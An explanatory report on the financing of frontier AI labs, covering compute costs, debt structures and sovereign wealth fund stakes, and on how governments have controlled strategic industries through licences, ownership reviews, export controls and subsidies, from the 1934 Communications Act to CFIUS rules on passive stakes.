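# State money and state control in frontier AI: sovereign wealth funds and the treatment of AI labs as strategic assets

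## What frontier AI costs, and what sovereign funds and strategic assets are

Frontier labs are companies that train general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI and Anthropic, both in San Francisco, are the best known. Their costs have outgrown what venture capital, the usual source of money for young technology companies, can supply. States now cover part of the difference, mainly through investment funds they own. Over the same years, governments began to control the labs through ownership reviews, export licences and exclusion from public contracts, powers they had developed for telephone companies, chipmakers and arms suppliers. A lab may therefore have a foreign state as a shareholder while its own government is both a customer and the authority that licenses its exports.

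### What a lab buys, and when it pays

An AI lab's largest cost is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity it needs to train and run its models. During training, a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, estimates that the long final run that produces the model for sale accounts for less than 25% of research spending on compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest pays for experiments, failed attempts and models that the company never releases. Inference, the running of a finished model to answer users, also takes compute, and its cost grows with use. Labs also pay staff, partly in shares, which saves cash.

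Serving users can be profitable if the cost of training is left out. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis, cited in the trade magazine R&D World, estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on inference had passed 70% by May 2026, meaning that less than 30 cents of each dollar from customers went on the computing needed to serve them. But a lab must pay for training before it has anything to sell, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, called that upfront cost "really big".

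OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, close to half of it with Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the newsletter capefearadvisors. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained the figures and the Financial Times verified them. Anthropic looked healthier in the first half of 2026, with revenue of $16.286 billion against $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The ratio of revenue to compute expense then fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that Anthropic attributed the drop mainly to $5 billion of costly short-term compute.

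Capacity rented at short notice is expensive, so labs have a reason to sign purchase commitments, which are contracts that bind them to pay for chips or data-centre capacity in future years. OpenAI has made very large ones. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's at roughly $800 billion, or about twelve times its yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, so it is not short of cash at the moment. But that would cover only about a sixth of its commitments, and most of the rest has to come from customers it does not yet have or from new investors.

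Construction adds another delay. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that an American data centre takes about 24 months from project approval to running chips. A 100-megawatt site brings in no money until it opens, and nearly $200 million a month once it runs at full capacity. The chips usually arrive near the end of the work, so less money is tied up during construction than one might expect. But developers who borrow often have to secure the loan in advance, and interest builds up through any delay.

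### The price of one gigawatt

The industry measures large data centres by the electricity they can draw. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the demand of 850,000 American homes. *Financing the AI Buildout*, by the Columbia Business School economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), puts the cost of a one-gigawatt AI campus at about $41 billion. The breakdown below multiplies his figures for a 200-megawatt campus by five.

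| Part of the campus | Cost | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and other computing equipment | $28 billion | 68% |
| Buildings, including cooling | $11 billion | 27% |
| Power connections and substations | $2 billion | 5% |

Van Nieuwerburgh uses Morgan Stanley's projection that the whole buildout will be funded with about 60% equity (owners' money) and 40% debt (borrowed money). Applied to this campus, that split gives $24.6 billion of equity and $16.4 billion of debt, though the split at a single site may be quite different.

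Buildings and power equipment last a long time and lenders know how to value them, so debt often covers 70% to 80% of their cost, or about $9 billion to $10 billion here. That leaves $6 billion to $7 billion of the debt for the $28 billion of computing equipment, about a quarter of its price. The other $21 billion or so has to come from equity, which therefore pays for most of the equipment that loses value fastest.

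The cost of a data centre depends heavily on how long its computing equipment lasts. In a separate model, Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year. The figure rises to $13 billion if the equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven, though nobody has yet run the current generation of chips for that long.

Other estimates of the construction cost differ moderately. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives $35 billion to $60 billion. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, expects up to $47 billion with Nvidia's next generation of chips, plus $1.3 billion a year for electricity, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The estimates differ partly because they define a gigawatt differently. Van Nieuwerburgh counts all the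 power a campus draws, including cooling, while Epoch AI counts only the power for computing equipment, so a one-gigawatt data centre is larger under Epoch AI's definition.

### Ways to pay, and what the payer gets

Until recently, the large cloud companies could pay for most of this from their own earnings. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle will exceed $800 billion in 2026, more than their combined operating cash flow for the first time. In *Financing the AI boom*, Bank for International Settlements economists Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees likewise expect companies to turn from cash flow to debt.

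A lab can raise money by selling new shares. The buyer gets part ownership, which means a claim on future profits and usually some votes. The lab does not have to repay the money by any fixed date, and the buyer can lose the whole investment if the lab fails. Some investors accept, or have to accept, a passive stake, which comes without a board seat, access to non-public technical information or a say in important decisions. These limits matter most when the buyer is a foreign state, because they let the state profit from the company without, at least formally, having any influence over it.

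Lenders to an AI lab get interest, a repayment date and usually collateral, but no share of the profits if the lab does well. They care mostly about whether the lab will still be paying in five or ten years, and a young company has little history for them to judge. As Van Nieuwerburgh points out, OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating and could not support large infrastructure loans alone. They instead rent capacity from cloud companies that have good ratings, and so rely indirectly on those companies' credit.

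Suppliers can fill the same gap by letting a lab pay later or guaranteeing its debts to others, in return for selling more of their product. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) gives the clearest example, the nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres. For the chips, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company that exists only for this deal. It buys racks of Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the investors. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors have a claim on the racks. Broadcom, a chip company that gains from each rack sold, covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

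Interest rates give a rough price for Broadcom's guarantee. The largest guaranteed portion of the debt pays 5.75%, and the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%. The difference overstates the guarantee's value, because holders of the guaranteed debt are also repaid first. Google gave similar support for data-centre rent, and at one site it received rights to acquire shares in the developer.

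Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. Investors put together much of the money before Anthropic's revenue took off in 2026, which supports this conclusion. But only $4.5 billion of the chip debt depended on Anthropic's own promise and the resale value of the racks, so the case is better evidence of lenders' trust in Broadcom and Google than of their trust in frontier labs.

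A stock-market listing lets the general public buy a company's shares. Buyers can sell them on any trading day and receive the regular disclosures that securities law requires, but they do not necessarily get control. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before listing in the United States, each ordinary Class A share carries one vote. A special share held by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust run by financially disinterested trustees generally elects a majority of the board. The company's strategic business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits but almost no votes. A state fund that bought Class A shares on the exchange would own part of Anthropic but have very little say in how it is run.

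What the public gets back for its money depends on the form the money takes. American states commonly exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, and in return they get a building and some local activity, but no shares. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that typical state tax incentives account for $338 million of the roughly $10 billion that a 100-megawatt data centre is worth over its life, while a year's delay takes away more than $500 million. They advise governments to speed up permits rather than offer incentives. A government can also support a company without paying anything at the start, through a backstop, which is a promise, or merely a general expectation, that it will cover the company's debts if the company cannot. The public then carries a risk and may receive nothing for it. When a state buys shares, it gets what any other shareholder gets. Most of the state money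 in frontier labs has come in this way, through sovereign wealth funds.

### Sovereign wealth funds

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund that buys shares and other assets on the state's behalf. *Sovereign Wealth Funds 2026*, published in June 2026 by IE University in Madrid, counts 109 such funds, with $15.1 trillion in assets as of April 2026. The previous edition, eighteen months earlier, counted 104 funds with $13.2 trillion. Only about half of the increase in assets came from growth in existing portfolios. New funds added close to $350 billion, and the rest came from changes in what the researchers count, so the total is best treated as approximate.

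For comparison, Van Nieuwerburgh expects the American data-centre buildout to cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. The funds' trillions are already invested elsewhere, so a fund needs new income or has to sell something to invest in AI. IE University finds that funds are selling older property, utility and private-equity holdings and buying into AI, data centres and electricity grids.

The term "sovereign wealth fund" covers institutions with little in common. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global is a savings fund that invests the country's oil and gas revenue abroad for later generations. It holds $2.1 trillion, about a seventh of all sovereign wealth fund assets. Its task is to earn a return, and it has no mandate to develop any particular industry.

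Governments set up strategic investment funds to draw in private investment, fill gaps in the market or strengthen chosen sectors at home. About 80% of the sovereign funds in the European Union are of this type. All eleven EU funds together hold €108 billion, about a seventeenth of what Norway's fund holds. France's strategic fund, Bpifrance, has backed the French model developer Mistral AI as a national champion.

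MGX, in Abu Dhabi, belongs to a newer group of funds that might be called technology vehicles. The state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 launched it in March 2024 to invest in AI and the infrastructure around it. It made nine deals in the eighteen months to December 2025, with a median size of $4 billion, compared with $215 million for sovereign funds in general. Press reports often give its size as $50 billion, which IE University treats as a target that includes other people's money and debt, so the figure should not be read as what MGX owns. Technology vehicles and older funds from the Gulf and Singapore now take part in the frontier labs' largest funding rounds.

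### Strategic assets

A strategic asset is a company or technology whose loss, foreign control or misuse a government treats as a matter of national security. The definition depends on how governments treat the asset rather than on how valuable it is, so even a small supplier of one military component can qualify.

The security case for treating frontier AI as a strategic asset rests mainly on computer security. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), both at the University of Surrey, argue that access to the best models is becoming part of a country's cyber defence, and that the state where a lab is based can cut off that access. Their main evidence is a June 2026 order in which the US Commerce Department required licences before Anthropic could provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones,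 so it switched the models off for everybody, including companies and government users in allied countries. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings, and they describe dependence as a future danger that will grow as models improve.

Governments that call something strategic may want quite different things from it. One aim is to keep foreign rivals from owning the company, copying its technology or using its products. Ownership reviews and export controls serve that aim, but they give the government neither money nor a working model. Another aim is reliable supply for the state itself, so that its army, hospitals and power grid can count on the technology in a crisis. A government can pursue this by hosting data centres, signing long contracts or paying for a lab of its own. In 2025, by Phillips-Robins and colleagues' figures,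 the United States hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute and the European Union less than 5%, so the two face very different supply problems. A state may also want a share of the gains, through taxes or shareholdings. A small country with a rich fund can seek that share in a lab on another continent, where it has no legal power.

These aims can conflict. The June order was aimed at security from foreigners, but it made supply less reliable for American allies. Anthropic also lost access to paying customers, which is bad for its shareholders, including any government that holds shares. Foreign state investment creates another conflict, because the money helps a lab build the data centres that its home government wants to rely on but also gives another government a stake in a company that the home government wants to protect.

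## 1934 to 2022: how governments came to treat telecoms and chipmakers as strategic

Governments wanted foreign capital and feared foreign influence long before AI. In the United States, these concerns first came into conflict over radio and telephone networks, and then in the 1980s over computer chips. The government decided who could run a telephone network and on what terms, whereas it paid chipmakers to build in the United States and restricted what they could sell abroad. Its 2026 orders against AI labs relied on export and procurement law, so they are closer in form to its treatment of chipmakers, but telecoms offer a much longer record of the effects of government control.

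### Licences, prices and owners under the Communications Act

The Communications Act of 1934 put American telephone and radio companies under one regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Under section 214, a carrier needs the FCC's authorisation before it operates a line. The FCC considers whether the service is in the public interest, and can attach conditions or withdraw the authorisation later. This requirement gives the government some control over companies it doesn't own, but it can also keep competitors out. MCI applied in 1963 to run a microwave link between Chicago and St Louis in competition with AT&T, which had a near-monopoly, and the FCC took six years to agree. In 1999 the FCC made entry easier by giving every carrier a blanket authorisation for domestic lines. It kept the power to revoke any single company's authorisation, as its *Order on Revocation and Termination*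 (2021) explains.

The Act also made telephone companies common carriers, a status that Congress took from railway law. A common carrier must serve anyone who makes a reasonable request, at just and reasonable prices and without unfair discrimination between customers. About a third of American households had a telephone in the mid-1930s and about nine in ten by 1970, though rising incomes explain part of the increase. Lines to remote places rarely pay for themselves, and AT&T covered much of the loss by charging more for long-distance calls. Today the subsidy comes from a levy on carriers, who generally pass it on to customers. By the end of 2024 the levy had risen above 35% of the carriers' interstate and international revenue.

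Section 310 limits foreign ownership only of companies with radio licences, which include the mobile networks. A foreign government cannot hold such a licence at all. According to the FCC, foreign investors may own at most 20% of a company that holds a broadcast or common-carrier licence. The benchmark for the company's American parent is 25%, but the FCC can allow more. In 2001 it let Deutsche Telekom, whose largest shareholder was the German state, buy the American mobile operator VoiceStream. VoiceStream is now T-Mobile US, one of the three national mobile networks, so a stricter reading of the law might have left Americans with one fewer competitor in the market. It is hard to know how much other investment the limits have kept out, because investors who stay away file no applications.

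### How China Telecom lost its licence

Section 310 does not apply to a carrier that uses only cables and leased lines, so a foreign state can own one outright. China Telecom (Americas) was a Delaware company, wholly owned by a listed Chinese firm in which a Chinese state company held about 71%. The FCC authorised its international services in 2001 and 2002. During a reorganisation in 2007, the company gave American security agencies a letter of assurances, promising, among other things, to take all practicable measures against unauthorised access to customer records and to tell the agencies of material changes. The FCC made the authorisations conditional on that letter.

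The Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments carried out such reviews as an informal group known as Team Telecom, which had no deadline. China Mobile, another state-owned carrier, applied in 2011 and waited until 2018 for the agencies' advice. They recommended refusal. The FCC (2019) followed the advice and said the agencies had never before recommended refusing an application on security grounds. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) noted that critics had complained for years that the group lacked structure and transparency.

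In April 2020 the White House's *Executive Order 13913* (2020) turned the group into a formal committee under the Attorney General. The committee questions the applicant. Once the chair judges the answers complete, the committee has 120 days to decide whether standard conditions can deal with any risk the licence poses. If they cannot, it takes up to 90 more days. The Director of National Intelligence also gives the committee a written threat assessment. The committee can then raise no objection, propose conditions or recommend refusal, and the FCC makes its own decision. The committee can also review existing licences and recommend revocation.

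HWG (2020), another law firm, pointed out that the committee could keep asking questions for months or years before the 120-day deadline began to run. HWG also saw a new danger for companies already in the market. The agencies had previously sought to revoke a licence only when its holder broke its promises, but now they could do so after reassessing the risk.

Five days after the order, the agencies recommended that the FCC revoke China Telecom's authorisations. The FCC asked the company to respond and opened formal proceedings in December 2020. In November 2021 it revoked the authorisations and gave the company 60 days to stop service. It found that the Chinese government could control the company and use it to intercept or misroute American communications, and that the company had broken two of its five promises from 2007.

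China Telecom replied that the security finding was speculation about things that had not happened. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument in *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022). The company had not disputed who owned it, or that it was technically able to monitor unencrypted traffic and send American data through China. The judges held that these facts were enough to support the finding, and that the FCC could decide the case on written submissions without live witnesses. The FCC also revoked the authorisations of China Unicom, a third state-owned carrier. The Ninth Circuit, another appeals court, upheld that decision in *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (2024), with one of the three judges dissenting.

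A government with a licensing law can therefore remove a company for what its owner might do, without proving any harm. But excluding such companies does not end the threat. In late 2024 American officials said Chinese hackers had broken into at least nine American telecom companies, including AT&T and Verizon, neither of which has a Chinese owner.

### British Telecom's golden share

Britain started from full state ownership. In 1984 the government sold 50.2% of British Telecom (BT) for about £3.9 billion and then needed other ways to steer the company. BT's licence required it to serve the whole country. A price formula also capped annual increases in a basket of its charges at three percentage points below inflation, cutting those charges by about 14% in real terms over the first five years. The formula had no penalty for poor service, and by 1987 customers were complaining loudly about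 repairs and broken phone boxes.

The government also kept a golden share, a small special shareholding that lets a government veto specified company decisions. BT's articles of association barred anyone from holding more than 15% of the shares, and BT could not change that rule without the government's consent. The veto cost the Treasury almost nothing, but shareholders lost out because nobody could offer them a premium for control and BT's managers had little reason to fear a takeover. The government gave up the share in 1997. In 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled that a similar British share in the airport company BAA unlawfully restricted the movement of capital.

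BT's next security problem concerned its purchases, and a golden share would not have helped with it. In 2005 BT signed a contract for network equipment with Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer. Officials had known of Huawei's interest since 2003, but Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee later found that nobody told ministers until 2006.

### Keeping Huawei out, and cutting it off

Western governments eventually stopped their own carriers from using Huawei's equipment, and the United States also tried to stop Huawei from getting American technology.

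Huawei's main American customers were small rural carriers that wanted cheap equipment. In 2019 the FCC barred them from spending federal subsidies on it, and Congress then set up a programme to pay for its removal. According to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), the carriers' approved cost estimates came to $4.98 billion, but Congress voted only $1.9 billion. The FCC borrowed the missing $3.08 billion in March 2025. Carriers had certified 53 of 126 projects as finished by June 2026, a month after the deadline for most of them. The FCC repaid the loan in September, helped by the proceeds of a radio spectrum auction (FCC 2026). Auction money normally goes to the Treasury, so the public still bore the cost. In 2020 Britain told its carriers to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Ministers expected the decision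 to cost up to £2 billion and to delay 5G by two to three years.

The export controls began in May 2019, when the US Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 affiliates on its Entity List. American companies then needed a licence to supply them. New Huawei phones lost Google's apps, and later the chips for 5G. *Who Bears the Costs of Technology Sanctions?* (Elsas-Nicolle, Li and Verboven) compares Huawei's phones with those of other Chinese brands before and after the listing. Huawei's sales fell by 74.1% relative to the others and its prices by 19.5%. Since both fell, the likely reason is that buyers wanted Huawei's phones less.

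Elsas-Nicolle and colleagues then used a model of the phone market to estimate that European consumers lose $1.31 billion if all Huawei phones lack both features, and $3.12 billion if Huawei leaves the market altogether. American consumers lost almost nothing, because Huawei had only about 1% of their market. Apple gained little, and most of Huawei's customers went to Samsung, Xiaomi and similar brands. The American security measure thus largely harmed allies, as happened again when the June 2026 order cut off Anthropic's foreign users.

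The damage to Huawei as a whole took time to appear. *Huawei blames U.S. ban for $12 billion in lost revenue last year* (Barrett, 2020) reported that the company's revenue rose by 19.1% in 2019, although Huawei said it had lost $12 billion of projected revenue. The large drop came in 2021, when the company expected revenue to fall by 28.9%, according to NDTV. Part of that drop reflects the sale of Huawei's Honor phone brand in late 2020, which it sold because of the sanctions. MITRE (2022), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, took the fall as a sign of serious damage. It also saw no rise in Huawei's chip patents and inferred that the company was not trying to develop chip technology itself. That inference did not hold up well, since in 2023 Huawei began selling a 5G phone with a chip of its own design, made in China.

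*Backfire* (2025), by ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours the technology industry, argues that the controls failed. Huawei's share of the world market for telecom equipment rose from 29% in early 2018 to 31% in 2024, and American suppliers lost more than $33 billion of sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024. The market share includes China, where American rules could not stop carriers from buying Huawei's equipment, and nobody knows what the share would have been without sanctions. Still, the controls most clearly damaged Huawei's phone business, while the security worry had been about its network equipment, where it kept its lead.

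### Sematech

The United States came to treat its chipmakers as strategic because they were falling behind. Japan overtook the United States in chip production in 1985, and the Pentagon feared that American weapons would come to depend on foreign components. In 1987 fourteen American companies set up Sematech, a research consortium in Texas that worked on manufacturing methods and sold no chips. The Defense Department paid about $100 million a year, roughly half the budget. Each member paid 1% of its chip revenue, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Only American-owned firms could join, and Sematech turned down Hitachi's American subsidiary, according to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996).

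Congress let Sematech's member companies run the research and limited the Pentagon's power to change it. *Federal Research* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, approved of this arrangement but found that Sematech had promised too much by aiming for world leadership by the end of 1992. GAO expected American firms to match Japan in equipment by then, but thought Japanese factories would still have lower costs because they would get more working chips from each batch. The consortium's own history, *SEMATECH 1987–1997*, claims that the American industry had regained the lead by 1992. GAO had less reason to flatter the programme, but its assessment concerned equipment, while the history's claim covers the whole industry.

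It is harder to tell whether the companies needed public money. Irwin and Klenow considered two reasons to form a consortium. One is to commit members to research that helps the whole industry but that no firm would fund alone, which should raise their total research spending. The other is to share work that each member would otherwise do separately, which should lower it.

The second effect can be large. Suppose fourteen equal members each contribute 1% of sales and the government matches their contributions. The consortium then spends 28% of one member's sales. If each dollar of that research replaces only ten cents of a member's own, the member can still cut its own research by 2.8% of sales. After its 1% contribution, its total research spending can fall by 1.8% of sales with no loss of knowledge.

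Irwin and Klenow compared members with other American chip firms and estimated that Sematech cut members' research spending by about $300 million a year. They concluded that the companies were mainly sharing work, which firms have every reason to do without a subsidy. Their data covered only six of the fourteen members. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, also objected to the reasoning, because in standard economic models even a joint commitment can lower spending if the benefits to other firms are small. They noted that members kept paying after federal money ended in 1996, and paid more than before. This suggests that the research was worth having, but also that the members could have afforded it themselves, so it adds little support for a subsidy.

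### The October 2022 chip controls

Earlier US controls on China had mostly targeted particular companies or military uses. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted a whole class of technology for the entire country. Exporters needed a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips or the equipment to make advanced chips, and Americans needed permission to help advanced Chinese chip factories. The rules also applied to many chips made abroad with American software or machines, so they covered Taiwan's TSMC, which manufactures most of the world's best AI chips.

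The rules required a licence for any chip that met two thresholds. The first was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. The second was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second, which matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. It could do 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992, and it exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

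Nvidia soon offered China the A800, which had the same processing power but was legal to export because it exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. The department dropped the data-exchange test a year later, by which time Chinese companies had bought large numbers of the adapted chips. Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits, and in April 2025 the government required a licence for that as well. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and supply contracts, and said it could not ship a further $2.5 billion worth that quarter.

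The controls held back Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese lab DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. The controls also gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from domestic chipmakers, which had struggled to win customers from Nvidia. Which effect matters more depends on how quickly Chinese chip manufacturing catches up.

### The CHIPS Act

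Two months before those controls, Congress had passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $39 billion to help build and equip chip factories in the United States and $11 billion for research. Companies could also claim a tax credit for 25% of their investment.

A company that takes a grant may not materially expand chip production in China for ten years. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an existing plant in China can add at most 5% to its capacity if it makes advanced chips and 10% if it makes older ones, with an exception for older chips made mainly for Chinese customers. The department can reclaim the whole grant if a company breaks the rule. The grants therefore gave the US government influence over factories abroad, including those of Korean and Taiwanese companies. That influence would have been harder to get through export law alone.

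Companies that received more than $150 million also had to share unexpected profits. If a project's cash flow beat the company's forecast by an agreed margin, the government would receive part of the excess, up to 75% of the grant. TSMC's grant for its Arizona factories was $6.6 billion, so the government could recover at most $4.95 billion this way, whereas a shareholder's gains have no cap. In August 2025 the government went further with Intel and took shares in exchange for money that included CHIPS grants not yet paid out.

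Results so far are mixed. TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024, and its planned investment there was about ten times its grant. But it had announced the first factory in 2020, before the Act, so some of the investment would have happened anyway. Intel received the largest award, $7.86 billion, and has delayed its new Ohio site to 2030 or later. In August 2026 GAO found that the Commerce Department had still not met all the requirements Congress set for the chip programmes, Manufacturing Dive reported.

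Other countries subsidise chips too, and critics fear that governments will bid against each other for the same factories. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) note in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* that subsidies can also benefit other countries when the industry's knowledge crosses borders. But a government that subsidises chipmaking for security reasons wants the factory at home, so cheaper chips from abroad don't meet its goal.

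### Arms and nuclear suppliers

The rules for arms makers are stricter, but they still allow foreign owners. A company needs a security clearance to work on secret contracts, and if it has a foreign owner, the Pentagon requires measures to reduce that owner's influence. Under a proxy agreement, American citizens with clearances hold the owner's voting rights, and the owner keeps the profits but has a say in only a few major decisions. Under a looser arrangement called a special security agreement, the owner may have directors on the board, but independent American directors outnumber them. Britain's BAE Systems runs its American business under such an agreement and is one of the Pentagon's largest suppliers. These arrangements add a second layer of management and prevent the parent from seeing much of its subsidiary's work.

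The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the nuclear power industry to private companies but forbade reactor licences for any company under foreign ownership, control or domination. In 2012 a licensing board ruled that a planned reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland could not get a licence, because EDF, a power company controlled by the French state, had bought out its American partner. The reactor was never built. In 2024 Congress eased the rule for owners from allied countries. The 1954 Act also makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person is a private researcher with no government contract.

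### Seven instruments in three industries

The table sets out the instruments as governments have used them, mainly in the United States, with results and costs where there is evidence.

| Instrument | Telecoms | Chipmakers | Arms and nuclear suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating licence | Let the FCC remove China Telecom; made MCI wait six years to enter | None for making chips | Required for reactors; secret arms work needs a clearance |
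| Foreign-ownership limit | 20% direct, 25% benchmark for parents; exceptions allowed T-Mobile's German owner in | No fixed limit, but CFIUS reviews purchases | Blocked the Calvert Cliffs reactor; BAE accepts limits on its control |
| Duty to serve | Helped spread telephones; the levy behind it passed 35% of the revenue it covers | No general duty, though defence orders can take priority | Defence orders can take priority |
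| Subsidy with conditions | $4.98 billion in approved costs to replace Chinese equipment | Sematech, about $100 million a year; CHIPS Act, $39 billion for factories | Government pays for much weapons research through contracts and limits nuclear operators' liability |
| Export control | Cut Huawei's phone sales by 74% relative to rivals; cost American suppliers over $33 billion, by ITIF's estimate | Restricted China's access to AI chips; cost Nvidia a $4.5 billion charge in one quarter | Long-standing licences for weapons and nuclear technology |
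| State shareholding | Britain's golden share protected BT from takeover until 1997 | Intel, from August 2025 | Rare in the United States; Britain holds golden shares in BAE and Rolls-Royce |
| Exclusion of suppliers | Huawei and ZTE; 53 of 126 removal projects finished by June 2026 | Federal agencies must stop buying products with certain Chinese chips from December 2027 | Pentagon paused F-35 deliveries for a month in 2022 over a Chinese alloy |

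## 2005 to 2018: the first alarm over sovereign investors, and what studies found

American telecom and nuclear licences limited foreign ownership, but most other industries had no such rule. The president could block a foreign purchase on security grounds but had done so only once, in 1990, when George H. W. Bush ordered a Chinese state company to sell a maker of aircraft parts. In 2005 and 2006, two bids by state-owned companies set off a fight in Congress over foreign government ownership.

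### Oil, ports and banks

In June 2005 the Chinese oil company CNOOC offered $18.5 billion in cash for Unocal, a Californian oil producer that had already accepted a lower offer from Chevron. CNOOC's state-owned parent and a Chinese state bank planned to lend it about $13 billion, some of it interest-free, and critics complained that no private bidder could get such terms. Others worried about American energy supplies, although most of Unocal's reserves were in Asia. The House of Representatives voted 398 to 15 for a resolution calling for a thorough review. CNOOC withdrew in August, before the government had ruled, and Unocal's shareholders accepted less from Chevron.

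The next dispute was over DP World, a port operator owned by the government of Dubai, which was buying the British company P&O for $6.8 billion. P&O ran terminals at six American ports. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, cleared the deal in January 2006 after a 30-day review. Members of Congress then learned of it from the press and were furious. The Coast Guard and customs service would have stayed in charge of port security, but a House committee voted 62 to 2 to stop the deal, and DP World promised to sell the American terminals.

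Both companies had wanted full control, but the sovereign wealth funds that bought into Western banks from late 2007 asked for much less, and the banks badly needed the money. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority put $7.5 billion into Citigroup for up to 4.9% of the shares, just below the level at which American securities law requires an investor to disclose its stake. It got no board seat or role in management. China Investment Corporation accepted similar limits when it put $5 billion into Morgan Stanley.

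These were poor investments. The Abu Dhabi fund had agreed to convert its holding into shares at a price of at least $31.83 each, but Citigroup traded at about $4 when the first conversion came due in March 2010. *Sovereign Wealth Fund Investment Patterns and Performance* (Bortolotti, Fotak and colleagues, 2009) reported more than $57 billion of losses on the funds' listed holdings by March 2009. If the funds had wanted political influence in Western finance, they had paid a great deal for it and had agreed to give up the usual means of exercising it.

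### The Santiago Principles

The funds still faced suspicion, and they responded with a voluntary code. In October 2008 a group of 26 countries, working with the International Monetary Fund, published the 24 Santiago Principles. A fund that follows them publishes its purpose, its governance rules and relevant financial information. It invests for financial return and states any other aims in its published investment policy. It does not use privileged information from its government to compete with private investors.

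A fund can therefore have political aims and still comply, as long as it discloses them. Nobody enforces the code. *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar, 2013) pointed out that the Abu Dhabi fund continued to publish only its average returns over 20 and 30 years. IE University counted 44 funds as members of the international forum behind the principles in 2026, about 40% of the funds in the university's ranking. Norway's fund and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund were not members, though the Saudi fund had published an assessment of its own compliance. Membership is a weak guide to openness, since Norway's fund publishes a yearly list of every company it owns shares in.

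### How CFIUS got its powers

Host governments relied more on their own laws. President Ford had set up CFIUS in 1975 to monitor foreign investment, without any power to stop it. In 1988, after the Japanese computer maker Fujitsu tried to buy the chipmaker Fairchild, Congress let the president block a purchase that would give a foreigner control of an American business. CFIUS reviewed these purchases, and the president could block one only if there was credible evidence of a threat to national security that other laws could not deal with.

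The ports dispute led Congress to write CFIUS into law in 2007. The law required CFIUS to report to Congress and to carry out a longer, second-stage investigation when a foreign government controlled the buyer, unless senior officials decided that the deal posed no threat. But reviews still covered only purchases that could bring control, so an investor could take a small stake in a sensitive company, sit on its board and see its technical plans without review.

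The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA) dealt with that gap by extending reviews to some minority stakes in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The Treasury's detailed rules, published in the Federal Register as *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), took effect that February.

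A buyer can now file a declaration, generally no more than five pages long, and get a response within 30 days, or file a full notice, which starts a 45-day review. If concerns remain after the review, CFIUS has another 45 days to investigate, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances, and the president then has 15 days to decide. That makes 120 days at most, but companies often withdraw and refile to get more time. CFIUS considers what the buyer might do, what weakness in the American business it could exploit, and how bad the damage would be.

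### What makes a stake passive

For minority stakes, the test depends on rights rather than size. According to the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, CFIUS can review even a very small stake in one of the sensitive companies if the investor gets any of these:

- access to material technical information that is not public;
- a seat on the board, a place as an observer, or the right to nominate someone;
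- involvement, other than by voting its shares, in substantive decisions about the sensitive technology, infrastructure or data.

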